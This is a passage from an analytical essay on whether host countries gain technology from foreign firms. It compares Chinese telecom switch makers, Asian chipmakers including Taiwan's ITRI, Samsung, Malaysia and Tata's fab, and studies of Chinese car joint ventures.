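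Smith-Gillespie interviewed managers and engineers in the industry in January 2001 and concluded that joint ventures taught their staff to make a product but seldom to design one. One venture had a Chinese majority shareholder and did all its manufacturing in China. Its Chinese managers wanted to enter new markets, but they lacked the expertise to develop products themselves and had to wait while the foreign partner decided whether to launch the products through another venture. Neither Huawei nor ZTE appeared to have had a foreign joint venture. The conclusion about joint ventures fits Shanghai Bell less well, since its engineers did a large share of the adaptation, but even they were changing a Belgian design.

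*Making a Technological Catch-up* (Lee, 2005), which is based mainly on Korean and Taiwanese companies, similarly concludes that a country can start learning from foreign investment but cannot rely on it to develop technology. Foreign companies often refuse to sell or license their technology when a newcomer is ready to design its own product. If that is right, a host country's demands will work best while its companies have little capability and will get harder to enforce as those companies improve.

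The companies that actually learned from joint ventures also spent a larger share of their revenue on research than those that were only supposed to learn. In 2002 Putian, the successor to the ministry's industrial arm and so to the Chinese partner in Shanghai Bell, spent about 1 per cent of its revenue on research, compared with 10 per cent at ZTE and 19 per cent at Huawei. Putian's revenue may have included sales by its joint ventures, which would make this share look smaller than it was. Even so, its research budget was about a fifth of Huawei's, although its revenue was four times as large.

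### Spillovers, an open network and a friendly customer

Liu gives more weight to spillovers than to formal transfer. Shanghai Bell trained its customers, opened maintenance centres and circulated information about its switch. In a survey from the late 1990s, Chinese companies named trade exhibitions, specialist journals and information about foreign companies' products as their most important sources of technology. They also took foreign switches apart and copied what they could. Tan estimates that each big foreign supplier had spent more than ten years and billions developing its switch, while Chinese companies produced theirs in a few years for very little.

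Only some of these spillovers depended on the policy. The government's demands brought suppliers' factories to China, where engineers trained. But anyone could read a journal, visit an exhibition, or import a switch and take it apart. Even without joint ventures, Chinese companies would probably have produced a switch eventually, though nobody can say how much later.

The network's design also helped newcomers. China adopted an open standard, No. 7 signalling, that let switches from different makers work together. The network had six levels, from international exchanges down to villages, so a new company could start by selling small switches for the lowest level without replacing anything above it. Emiroğlu treats the choice of standard as a deliberate policy to let in many foreign suppliers and, later, Chinese companies.

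The market for mobile networks was much less open. China introduced the European GSM system in 1994, and the connection between two main parts of a GSM network was proprietary, so an operator had to buy both from the same supplier. In 1999 Chinese companies had only 3 per cent of the market for mobile network equipment, while they sold around 40 per cent of the switches for fixed lines, although the same government was dealing with many of the same suppliers. Chinese companies raised their share of the mobile market to 10 per cent by 2001, and in 2000 the size of the Chinese market helped persuade the American company Qualcomm to license its rival mobile technology to Huawei, ZTE and others. Bargaining still had some effect in mobile, but it took longer to produce local suppliers where newcomers could not connect their equipment.

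Accounts differ on how much protection Chinese companies had. Liu writes that the government did little to protect them after 1990. Smith-Gillespie describes government meetings at which phone operators signed contracts with Chinese manufacturers, official pressure to "buy local", and loans that helped operators do so. Tan also mentions favourable procurement rules. Liu may be right that foreign suppliers were free to compete, since they still held more than half the market in 2000. But a young company is in a much easier position when the state helps it find customers than when it has to rely on an open market alone.

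China's bargaining also depended on having several suppliers to choose from. Cisco dominated the market for high-performance routers, which direct internet traffic, both in China and worldwide. China asked Cisco for technology, but the company kept selling foreign-made routers because no competitor was strong enough to make it worry about losing the market. China had as many potential customers for routers as for switches, so a large market was not enough.

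### The first national champion

Great Dragon, which sold the HJD-04, looked for a while like the main winner. The government created it in 1995 by combining nine HJD-04 manufacturers and several research institutes. The press and public treated it as a national hero for breaking the foreign companies' dominance. In 1998 it shipped about 3 million lines, 13 per cent of the national total and more than any other Chinese company except Huawei. By 2001 it had fallen to last among the four leading Chinese companies in both revenue and technology.

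Former employees blamed wasted resources and a complicated management structure. Great Dragon also had an intellectual property dispute with the army institute that had helped design its switch. The government's policy of spreading the results of the HJD-04 research added to the difficulties, because many small factories began making the switch and competed on price until the business was hardly profitable. The same policy had helped Huawei and ZTE catch up.

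Liu thinks Great Dragon lost because it was state-owned and lacked the incentive to keep innovating, while Huawei and ZTE behaved like private companies. ZTE complicates this explanation because Smith-Gillespie classes it as state-owned and its founders included a factory under the aerospace ministry. Yet ZTE kept investing in research and new products, so how the state managed a company probably mattered more than whether it owned the company.

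This result is awkward for host governments because Chinese officials could push a foreign supplier into sharing technology and pay for a successful product, but the company they chose to sell it did not stay ahead. China benefited because it had several companies trying at once. If it had given the HJD-04 to Great Dragon alone and kept the others out, it might have ended up with a national champion but no competitive industry.

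### Korea, Brazil and India

China was one of several developing countries that tried to make their own switches. *Explaining Divergent Stories of Catch-up in the Telecommunication Equipment Industry* (Lee, Mani and Mu, 2012) compares China with Korea, Brazil and India.

Korea also began with foreign technology, but it made most of its demands on its own companies. In the late 1970s Koreans waited more than a year for a telephone, and a connection cost up to $3,000 on the black market. The government licensed foreign technology and had a public laboratory, ETRI, develop a Korean digital switch, the TDX, from a design by the Swedish company Ericsson. *Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (Mani 2005) describes how the state telephone company, Korea Telecom, specified what it needed, tested the results, paid the entire development cost of about $214 million and bought the switches. Four Korean companies,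 Samsung, LG, Daewoo and Hanwha, helped design the switch and shared production almost equally.

The average price of a digital switch in Korea fell from $491 a line in 1989 to $237 in 1993. Mytelka argued in an earlier study, which Mani cites, that a domestic alternative gives a government a powerful bargaining tool with foreign suppliers. So technical ability can create bargaining power as well as result from it. China's HJD-04, at about half the price of foreign switches, presumably had a similar effect.

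Mani counts 76 per cent of the lines in Korea Telecom's network at the end of 2003 as Korean designs. This includes 1.8 million lines of Samsung's S-1240, which has the same name as the Belgian switch that Shanghai Bell made and so may not be a Korean design. Without those lines, the share is 69 per cent. By about 2004 Samsung and LG had turned mainly to mobile phones and mobile networks, Hanwha had left the business, and Mercury, formerly part of Daewoo, was the only large company still concentrating on switches.

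Brazil also introduced a switch based on domestic technology, and prices there fell quickly as well.

India relied mainly on a public laboratory, C-DOT. According to *The dragon vs. the elephant* (Mani, 2005), C-DOT developed very advanced switches and passed the designs to public and private manufacturers that did no research of their own. The manufacturers could not improve the designs, so they depended on C-DOT for every new generation, and the government gave C-DOT no strategic direction. Affiliates of multinational companies came to dominate the Indian market. C-DOT still exists, and the trade magazine Communications Today reports that it licenses technology to the government-backed company ITI and the private company Tejas Networks.

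Korea built an industry without a policy like China's, which counts against the idea that hard bargaining with foreign suppliers is essential. India did not succeed despite having capable engineers and a good domestic design, so domestic research was not enough either. China and Korea both had manufacturers that did their own research and a state customer that bought from them. China used foreign suppliers as an extra source of knowledge for its manufacturers, and did so more forcefully than Korea.

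### Huawei receives the demands

In 2001 Huawei bid to supply a new mobile network for the operator China Unicom, but Motorola won the largest share and ZTE a small one. Liu writes that this forced Huawei to look for customers abroad. Some of those customers' governments then asked Huawei for the kind of help that China had once asked of the Belgians.

The African governments among them demanded much less. Algeria banned imports but still allowed kits. China's ministry, by contrast, had demanded chips and joint research, and it already had an institute and a factory that could use the results.

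## Semiconductors and the case that the host's own effort decides

Lall's followers think that what a host does with a technology after it arrives matters more than what the supplier hands over. They can still agree with the sceptics that suppliers hold back what they can, and with supporters of hard bargaining that pressure sometimes gets more out of them. The supplier provides drawings, process settings and perhaps a year of its engineers' time, but the learning comes afterwards, in the host's factories and at the host's expense. India's telephone switches fit this view, since a good laboratory design achieved little when the manufacturers using it did no research.

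Semiconductors provide the best evidence that the host's own effort decides whether a deal builds capability. Several Asian governments and companies bought older chip technology, with very different results. Taiwan started with a process that the leading American companies had already moved past, and it now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Malaysia has hosted foreign chip companies for more than fifty years and is still trying to move beyond the final stage of production. If effort decides the outcome, a determined host should build capability even under a poor deal, and generous terms should do little for a host that leaves the hard parts to the supplier.

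### Making a chip

Engineers first design a chip's circuit on computers, often using blocks licensed from other companies. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by adding and etching away one layer of material after another. In assembly and test, workers and machines cut the wafer into chips, put each chip in a protective package and check that it works. Assembly, which the industry calls the back end, needs the most workers and the least specialised knowledge, so foreign companies moved it to poorer countries first.

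Fabrication is hard to learn because a chip works only if every step goes right. Suppose, for illustration, that a process has 300 steps. If each step goes right 99.9 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent of the chips work (0.999 to the power of 300). If each goes right 99 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent work. A licence provides the instructions, but the new plant's engineers still have to find out which steps are failing on their own machines, and the plant loses money while they look. Chipmakers describe a process by the size of its smallest features, once in microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and now in nanometres (thousandths of a micron). Smaller features generally mean a more advanced process.

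### Taiwan buys an old process

In 1973 Taiwan's government merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). The next year, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, seven men planned a chip industry over breakfast in a Taipei shop. One of them was Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at RCA, then a leading American chipmaker. Pan told the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, that the technology would take four years and $10 million to establish, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* ITRI signed a licence with RCA on 5 March 1976.

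The $10 million, a little under $60 million in today's money, was the budget for the whole four-year project, according to *Chintay Shih*, the IT History Society's profile of the engineer who led the project's process team. Asterisk describes it as the price of the deal with RCA. The first account is more likely because ITRI also had to build a factory, so RCA probably received much less.

RCA's process had features of 7.5 microns when the best American plants were at 3, according to the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, but Taiwan's planners chose it anyway. They had assessed 14 companies and judged RCA the best at CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power, according to Robert Tsao, who worked on the project and later ran one of the companies that came out of it, in the Computer History Museum's oral history *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012). Low power use suited consumer electronics,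 then a young industry.

Accounts differ on how many engineers went to the United States. The IT History Society gives 19, who left in April 1976. Tsao remembers about 30. Business Next gives 35 to 40, who stayed six to twelve months, and Futu's *The hero behind Taiwan's semiconductor industry*, which cites the book *The New Argonauts*, gives 37, who stayed a year. The South China Morning Post calls the April group the first batch, so 19 is probably the size of that batch and the larger figures are probably totals. The engineers learned design, fabrication, packaging and testing.

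Forty engineers is not a large number, given that Huawei brought 12 Algerian engineers to Shenzhen for a much simpler plant. But the Taiwanese engineers came home to a factory where they had to make the process work themselves. According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), the planners turned down a turn-key plant, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, and had RCA transfer its manufacturing capabilities to ITRI instead. Construction of ITRI's demonstration factory started in 1976, while the engineers were still learning.

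The factory also had to sell its chips. Tsao told the Computer History Museum that the factory had to produce in volume at an economic cost, and prove that the business was viable, before ITRI passed the technology to private companies. RCA helped with sales by agreeing to buy back some of the wafers, according to Futu. Tsao did not count the project as research. Some Taiwanese officials and Chinese-American engineers had objected that the government should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing and sales to others.

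ITRI created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1980 to make chips commercially. The gap was still wide, and leading American and Japanese companies soon moved on to 1.5 microns, so the RCA process alone could not have kept UMC in business for long. ITRI kept developing new generations of the process and passing them to new companies. One was TSMC, which began in 1987 with technology from ITRI and the Dutch company Philips. TSMC made only chips that other companies designed, so it did not need successful products of its own. UMC began to adopt the same model in 1995. Another RCA trainee, Tsai Ming-kai, became chairman of MediaTek, which designs smartphone chips.

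Without the licence, Taiwan's engineers would have had to work out a whole manufacturing process from published papers. But the process RCA taught them was out of date within a few years, and most of what Taiwan can do now came from the work ITRI and its companies did after 1976.

### Samsung learns without a teacher

Samsung received far less help than ITRI did. It had made simple chips since 1974, and in February 1983 its founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to enter the market for DRAMs, the memory chips that hold a computer's data while it works. Samsung made agreements with Micron, a small American company, and with Sharp of Japan. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Hyundai, Apple, Dyson... The Decisive 'Business Moments' in Corporate Growth* reports that Samsung's engineers had to "learn on their own without being taught" and could not even take notes.

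Samsung had working samples of a 64K DRAM, which stores about 64,000 bits, by December 1983. Asia Business Daily describes the chip as Samsung's own development, completed in nine months. The online history *FAB / VOL. II* says Samsung built it from a Micron design that it bought for "a few million dollars". Both descriptions can be right, because a design specifies the circuit, but Samsung still had to work out how to make it in volume. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, Samsung built its new plant in six months, and the chip cut the company's lag behind the leaders from ten years to four.

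Samsung relied on the licence only briefly. It opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, hired Korean engineers there who had worked at American companies, and had them work in parallel with its engineers in Korea. Its 256K chip, which still used the Micron family of designs, followed in October 1984, about three years behind the leaders. By the 64-megabit generation of the 1990s, whose chips held a thousand times as much data as Samsung's first DRAM, the company was early enough to sell at the high prices that new chips fetch.

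Samsung is the best evidence for the third view. Micron sold it a memory chip design without teaching it, but Samsung still learned to design its own chips and then became a leader in the industry. It lost a great deal of money on the way, because American and Japanese competitors were producing more memory than the market could take. A company with less money behind it, or a less stubborn founder, might have stopped in 1985.

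Samsung's success also had limits. S. Kim, a University of Sussex researcher (not Linsu Kim), found that Korean companies had reached the frontier only in a narrow range of products. *Institutions and knowledge*, a study of Korean electronics, adds that Korean companies struggled to use the talents of their whole workforce. It also describes a long argument between scholars such as Alice Amsden, who credit the state for Korea's success, and others who credit the market. So "the host's own effort" can mean a public institute doing the early work, as in Taiwan, or a private company taking much of the risk, as in Korea.

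### Hua Hong and NEC in Shanghai

China had more money than Taiwan had in 1976 and a more willing supplier than Samsung found in Micron. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019) divides the country's chip plans since 1956 into four periods. The second period, from 1990 to 2002, produced two large projects. The first, Project 908, took so long that its manufacturing process was well out of date when the plant opened. The president of Hua Hong, the state company in charge of the second, Project 909, told Semiconductor Digest that the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it on 29 March 1996.

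Hua Hong and Japan's NEC formed a joint venture to build a $1.2 billion plant in Shanghai. The government pressed for speed, and the plant started seven months early, according to Tech Monitor. It made 64-megabit DRAMs with 0.35-micron features, starting at 5,000 wafers a month and aiming for 20,000. That process was only a generation or two behind the world's best, so China's starting point was at least as good as Taiwan's had been.

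NEC supplied the process, managed the plant in its early years and sold the memory chips. Chinese staff therefore learned to run a modern fab, a valuable skill that was new to the country. They had much less reason to learn how to choose products, find customers or develop the next process, because NEC did those things. When memory prices collapsed in 2001, the venture lost money and had to look for another business.

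By 2006, ten years after the State Council's approval, Hua Hong was making chips to other companies' designs in a plant that Design & Reuse's *ST expands China reach with HHNEC* (2006) called "aging". It was reportedly hoping to get the process for a newer plant from another foreign supplier, the European company STMicroelectronics. Taiwan was about to found TSMC ten years after the RCA licence.

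Hua Hong survived, later merged with another Shanghai company, and became one of China's larger makers of mature chips. But a newcomer, SMIC, soon overtook it. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, had spent about twenty years at the American company Texas Instruments and had run a chip company in Taiwan. Chang and the experienced engineers who came to SMIC from abroad had already learned how to build and improve a process, and few people at Hua Hong had had the chance to learn this.

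Hua Hong's record counts against measuring effort by spending. The Shanghai plant cost 120 times as much as Taiwan's whole RCA project, before adjusting for inflation, but the Chinese government's technical effort was much smaller than its financial one.

### Fifty years of assembly in Malaysia

Intel opened an assembly plant in Penang, in northern Malaysia, in 1972, and other foreign chipmakers followed. Malaysia now has about 13 per cent of the world's assembly, test and packaging business, according to Fortune (2025). This is a real capability, and India's new chip plants are drawing on it. IANS's *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end* (2026) reports that operators at an assembly plant in Gujarat went to Malaysia for training.

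Malaysian companies grew up around the foreign plants. Inari and Unisem assemble and test chips for customers abroad, ViTrox makes inspection machines, and some other local companies design chips. Malaysia did less well at fabrication. Silterra, backed by a state investment fund, opened a fab around 2000 but never came close to the Taiwanese companies in size or technology, and the fund sold it in 2021.

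Malaysia's minister for the economy, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, has described the problem in similar terms. In his ministry's May 2026 press statement, *Kerajaan Perkukuh Keupayaan IC Design Negara Melalui Kerjasama Strategik Malaysia–Arm* (2026), he said the country's strength in assembly was important but the industry could not stop there.

Taiwan and Korea also had foreign assembly plants, from the mid-1960s, but assembly alone did not take either of them into fabrication. Taiwan moved up when a public institute bought a manufacturing process and ran a factory, and Korea when a local company invested heavily in memory chips. Malaysia put more of its effort into attracting foreign investors with tax breaks and industrial zones. Those companies brought jobs and exports but kept most of their design and fabrication elsewhere, and nobody required them to do otherwise. Malaysia's government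 may well have wanted the jobs most, in which case its policy worked. But fifty years of hosting advanced companies did not by itself make the country a chipmaker.

### Malaysia's agreement with Arm

In March 2025 Malaysia made a deal with Arm to move into chip design. Arm is a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to others, including the makers of most smartphone chips. According to Fortune, Malaysia agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for seven of its high-end designs. The government hoped to develop ten local chip companies, each with annual revenue of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Arm agreed to train 10,000 people in Malaysia on its technology.

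The government passes the designs on to local companies through what it calls tokens. One kind gives a company Arm's Compute Subsystems, which are large, ready-made parts of a chip. The other gives it Arm Flexible Access, which Free Malaysia Today's *3 local firms get access to Arm Ltd's designs* (2026) describes as early access at lower cost. Three companies received four tokens in May 2026. By 21 August the government had offered eight tokens to five companies, according to Bernama's *Oppstar Technology, Alphaswift Industries Gain Access To Arm Technology*.

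Training is further behind. By early July 2026, 1,530 people had taken part in Arm's on-demand courses, against a target of 10,000 in four years. If the four years began when the deal did, the programme had trained about 96 people a month and needed to train about 265 a month from then on to reach the target. The minister gave the same figure, 1,530, seven weeks later. To speed up training, 12 universities agreed to a common approach that includes adding Arm's material to their teaching and counting it towards industrial training.

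The ministry has set a better test than most hosts do. It says it will judge the deal by products that companies can sell, intellectual property they register in Malaysia, skilled jobs and the number of local people in advanced design work. All of these are closer to outcomes than a count of trainees. The minister told a symposium in July that success "must not be measured only by investment approvals or factory openings", as Bernama's *Four Malaysian Companies Receive Six Arm Technology Approvals* (2026) reported. But the published figures so far count tokens and trainees, because there are no products yet. The government expects them by 2030 (The Star, *Malaysia targets Arm collaboration chips to enter production by 2030*, 2026).

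Arm's courses teach Arm's technology, just as Huawei's academies teach Huawei's. But design companies worldwide build on Arm's blocks, so the skill is useful at many employers. Arm's customers also have to design the rest of the chip themselves, and those that succeed reach the top level of capability.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the deal. The first three companies to receive tokens were designing chips before the government gave them anything. They might have licensed Arm's designs with their own money, more slowly or in smaller amounts. For them the deal is a subsidy, and it also creates capability only if they take on designs they would not otherwise have attempted.

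The deal is also under investigation by Malaysia's anti-corruption commission. In May 2026 the commission, which valued the deal at 1.1 billion ringgit, said its inquiry was nearly complete and that it had identified two people to be charged, according to Bernama's *RM1.1 Billion Semiconductor Deal Probe In Final Stages* (2026). The former economy minister who announced the deal, one of 22 witnesses by then, said all the paperwork had followed established procedures, as Bernama's *Rafizi Confident In Documentation For Arm Holdings Investment Deal* (2026) reported. Whatever the courts decide, a long investigation could deprive the deal of the steady political support that ITRI had for years.

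### Tata's plant in India

India's largest current deal resembles Taiwan's more closely. In September 2024 Tata Electronics, part of India's Tata Group, completed an agreement with Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Tata Electronics (2024) announced that PSMC would help design and build a fab at Dholera in Gujarat, license "a broad portfolio of technologies" and provide engineering support to transfer them. The fab would make up to 50,000 wafers a month, cost about $11 billion and create more than 20,000 direct and indirect jobs. The announcement included no measurable, dated target for what Indian engineers should be able to do.

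The schedule has slipped several times. In 2024 PSMC's chairman told an Indian newspaper that the plant would make its first chip, on a 28-nanometre process, by the end of 2026, according to DIGITIMES. By September 2025 Tata was planning for mid-2027, as Hsiao reported in *Rare earth shortage reportedly threatens to delay Tata Electronics' wafer fab plans*. In July 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said commercial operations would start in mid-2028. In September he said the first wafer was likely in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

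The starting technology has also become less advanced. TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) reported that production would rely mainly on a 90-nanometre process, which leading companies first used in about 2004. Tata said it had always planned to begin at 55 and 90 nanometres and add 28 later. That is hard to reconcile with its parent company's annual report, in which the group chairman called 28 nanometres the starting point, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to Start India's First Chip Fab with 90nm Technology*.

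On the third view, starting with an older process is not a bad sign in itself. PSMC said that technology transfers usually begin this way, and the RCA licence shows that a host can start well behind and still catch up. A plant that learns to make 90-nanometre chips reliably could do more for India than one that struggles to make 28-nanometre ones. The delay is more worrying, because the plant cannot learn from production until it starts making chips.

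Tata is preparing its staff much as ITRI did. It has sent more than 200 of them to PSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*, and has hired senior managers from Intel and GlobalFoundries. One person close to the project still called talent "the biggest gap". At the 2026 SEMICON India trade fair, Tata announced more partnerships to speed up the work, according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

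India's assembly plants have moved much faster. By July 2026, three of the 12 semiconductor projects the government had approved were in commercial production. One of them, an assembly plant in Gujarat, reached that stage 27 months after groundbreaking. More than two years after the agreement with PSMC, the Dholera plant has not produced a wafer. The contrast gives a fair idea of how much harder fabrication is than assembly. It is too early to know whether Tata's engineers will end up running PSMC's processes or developing their own.

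### What suppliers and export markets contributed

Taiwan's and Korea's own effort cannot fully explain their success, because they also needed companies willing to sell them technology. RCA's American competitors had already surpassed the process it licensed, so the licence brought it money at little risk. Micron was five years old, short of cash and under pressure from Japanese companies, while larger chipmakers had refused to license their memory designs to Samsung. Both sellers were sharing technology that was losing value. The sceptics would expect this, since a supplier has the least to lose from sharing technology that will soon be obsolete. Their argument also explains why Micron would sell Samsung a design but not let its engineers take notes.

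This helps the sceptics less than it seems to, because other hosts could buy old technology too. NEC's process was at least as close to the frontier when it reached Shanghai as RCA's was when it reached Taiwan, yet Hua Hong gained less from it than Taiwan did from RCA's. A willing supplier may have been necessary, but something else must explain why the results differed.

Export markets mattered as well. Home sales in Taiwan and Korea were too small to pay for chip plants, and customers in the United States and elsewhere bought most of what they made. Samsung also had some luck. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that raised the price of memory chips, just when Samsung was losing money on them. If the price had stayed low for another few years, Samsung's determination might now look like a mistake. But Malaysia had the same access to foreign markets and exported chips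 on a large scale throughout this period, so market access does not explain which of the three learned to make them.

A more serious objection is that Taiwan and Korea could draw on people most hosts do not have. Pan was an RCA engineer before ITRI existed, and some of the engineers RCA trained for ITRI already lived in the United States, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*. Samsung's Californian laboratory depended on Koreans who had learned at American companies. Decades of spending on education had given both places a good deal of absorptive capacity before the first licence, and a government without it cannot make up the difference in four years by trying harder.

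The third view also risks inferring effort from success. Effort should therefore be defined by things an observer could have checked at the time. Two criteria fit the cases here. One is whether the host's own engineers were responsible for making the process work, and the other is whether the host was already paying for the next generation of technology. ITRI and Samsung met both from the start. Hua Hong met neither at first, and Malaysia mostly met neither outside assembly. But there are only four cases, and criteria chosen afterwards can be made to fit them.

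The same effort may also achieve less now than it did in 1976. Taiwan's whole project cost under $60 million in today's money, while the Dholera plant will cost about $11 billion, of which the Indian government has agreed to pay up to half. Suppliers still sell older processes, but these are much further behind the frontier than they were, and governments now restrict exports of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. A country that worked as hard as Taiwan did could still become a competent maker of older chips. That would be a good result for many hosts, since cars and household appliances need many of these chips.

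## Does compelling a foreign firm to share add anything?

Supporters of hard bargaining disagree with both sceptics and Lall's followers about compulsion. Host countries learn something from foreign factories through spillovers even without it. Forcing a foreign company to share is therefore worthwhile only if the host gains more than it would from spillovers alone, and if the extra gain outweighs the drawbacks, which may include investors staying away or bringing older technology.

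We cannot tell from the history of telephone switches whether compulsion adds anything, because China's demands on Shanghai Bell were only one of several things that helped. Economists have since tried to isolate the effect of compulsion using data on many companies, nearly all of it from China. They have mostly studied joint ventures, because China required them in many industries and ownership records show which companies took part.

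### China's rule for carmakers

The best-studied case is China's car industry, where the idea of a joint venture came from a foreign company. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024) recount in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* that the head of General Motors suggested one to Chinese officials in October 1978, and Deng Xiaoping backed it. General Motors' board then rejected the investment, and the company stayed out of China until 1997.

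American Motors formed the first car venture in China in 1983, and Volkswagen formed the second in 1984. Both ventures mainly assembled imported kits. Tariffs on finished cars were 180 per cent or more, so a foreign carmaker could profit by shipping kits of an outdated model. China learned about as little from assembling them as Algeria later did from assembling Huawei's phone kits.

In 1994 the Chinese government rewrote the rules. It banned kit assembly, required the ventures to set up research centres, encouraged them to use local parts and limited the foreign partner to half the shares. Algeria also banned kits, and its phone factory closed. But foreign carmakers kept entering China, and by 2007 most of the large ones had a venture there. The limit on foreign shares lasted until 2022.

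### Comparing cars by their strengths

Bai and colleagues asked whether the Chinese partners in these ventures learned more than Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead, because all the partners were state-owned, while many of the other carmakers were private. The partners had also made almost no passenger cars before their ventures began, so their performance before and after can't be compared.

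The economists had unusually detailed data, however. From 2001 to 2014 the research company J.D. Power surveyed buyers of nearly every car model made in China. Owners reported the faults they found in the first 90 days and rated the car on many features. Their answers gave each model 19 scores, on things like the engine, the seats and fuel economy.

Bai and colleagues used these scores to compare the cars' patterns of strengths and weaknesses, leaving aside overall quality. BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance, for instance, made a car with a better engine but a worse interior than one from Toyota's venture with FAW. The cars that Brilliance and FAW made on their own differed in the same way. If that happens regularly, the Chinese companies are probably learning from their partners.

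Anything that makes a company better at everything, such as a subsidy or a good manager, raises all its scores together and so does not affect the comparison. The economists also excluded improvements common to a whole class of car. If every small car got a better engine in 2010, they did not count that as learning from a partner.

They then paired every Chinese company's own models with every joint-venture model on sale in the same year, which gave 13,946 pairs, of which 723 linked a venture to its own Chinese partner. When a venture's model scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher on some feature, the partner's own models of the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on that feature than other Chinese companies' models did. The equivalent figure for two models made by the same venture was 0.584, so the resemblance between a venture's models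 and its partner's was about 17 per cent as strong as the resemblance between models from the same venture.

To turn this into car quality, Bai and colleagues counted faults. In 2001 the partners' own models had 498 faults per 100 cars, while the ventures' models averaged 179 over the whole period. If a partner closes 9.8 per cent of that gap through its connection, the gain is:

(498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31 fewer faults per 100 cars.

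Faults in the partners' models fell by 375 per 100 cars between 2001 and 2014, and the connection accounts for 31 of those, or 8.3 per cent.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that companies catch up in overall quality at the same rate as they take on a partner's particular strengths, which the data cannot confirm. Even so, the result credits the joint ventures with less than the raw figures would suggest. In the first three years of the survey, the partners' cars had 485 faults per 100, compared with 348 for Chinese companies without a venture. By 2014 the partners were slightly ahead, at 123 against 133. The joint ventures do not necessarily explain all of this turnaround, because a company that starts with more faults has more to fix.

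### Other explanations for the resemblance

Foreign carmakers are unlikely to have chosen their early Chinese partners for strengths they already shared, since politics and chance settled many of those ventures. A Chinese minister who went to Germany in 1978 to court Daimler-Benz saw Volkswagens everywhere and drove to Volkswagen's headquarters instead, which began the talks that led to the Shanghai venture. The resemblance was also strongest for ventures formed before 2000, where the figure rises from 0.098 to 0.145.

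For ventures formed after 2000, however, the economists found no effect. They take this as a sign that learning is slow, which fits their finding that partners grew more alike over time and clearly resembled each other only after more than ten years. Partners might also have learned less from the later ventures for some other reason. None of these ventures was older than 14 by the end of the data, so it is hard to tell slow learning from no learning.

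Bai and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Partners with factories in different provinces still resembled each other, so nearness was not the whole cause. The resemblance was also no stronger where buyers knew about the connection, as it would have been if Chinese companies were copying a famous partner's reputation to please buyers. Licensing does not explain it either, because only 27 of the 10,626 patent transfers and licences recorded in the Chinese car industry between 2001 and 2019 came from a joint venture.

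Workers seem to have taken much of the knowledge with them when they changed jobs. The economists collected the job histories of 52,898 car-industry workers from LinkedIn. Of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27 per cent went to the venture's own partner, about three times as many as chance would predict. Partners also shared more parts suppliers with their ventures, an average of 12 for each pair of models compared with 5.4 for unconnected pairs. The economists estimate that worker movement accounts for 34 per cent of the extra learning and shared suppliers for 14 per cent. Both figures are rough, because LinkedIn users are not typical Chinese car workers and companies that already resemble each other may swap staff more often.

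If these estimates are right, about half of the benefit came through channels that ordinary foreign investment also opens, such as workers changing jobs and suppliers learning from the factory. The ownership rule seems to have widened those channels, partly by making it natural for engineers to move from the joint venture to its Chinese parent. Bai and colleagues expect China to lose little from having dropped the rule, because the quality gap had already narrowed so much.

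### Joint ventures across Chinese industry

Cars might be a special case, so it helps to look at manufacturing as a whole. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, matched a government list of joint ventures to financial and patent records for Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They found that foreign investors favoured partners that were larger, more productive, more active in exporting and patenting, and more likely to receive subsidies.

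So a partner's good results may have nothing to do with the venture. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared the change in each partner after it joined a venture with the change over the same years in companies that never joined one. They found that the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that investors spotted companies about to improve for reasons missing from the data. After joining, partners got about 7 per cent more output from the same workers and machines, and applied for about 5 per cent more patents. A second method put the productivity gain at 15 per cent.

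The gains were larger for partners that were young, small, private and without subsidies. Productivity rose most with British and American investors, and patenting rose most with German ones. Investors from Hong Kong added less, possibly because some of their money came from mainland China and was routed through Hong Kong to qualify for the privileges given to foreign capital, so it may have brought no foreign technology.

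Other Chinese companies gained too. Before 2002, each additional percentage point in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales was associated with about 0.9 per cent higher productivity at the other companies in that industry. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the figure rose to about 1.5 per cent. Companies that sold to joint ventures gained only after 2001.

Each joint venture seems to have passed more technology to other firms just as China was demanding less, which weakens the case for compulsion. To join the WTO, China promised to stop making market access conditional on technology transfer, and it dropped the joint-venture requirement for many activities. Joint ventures fell from 63 per cent of foreign investment in 1997 to about a fifth in 2012, when wholly foreign-owned companies took 77 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that investors brought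 better technology once they trusted China to keep to fixed rules.

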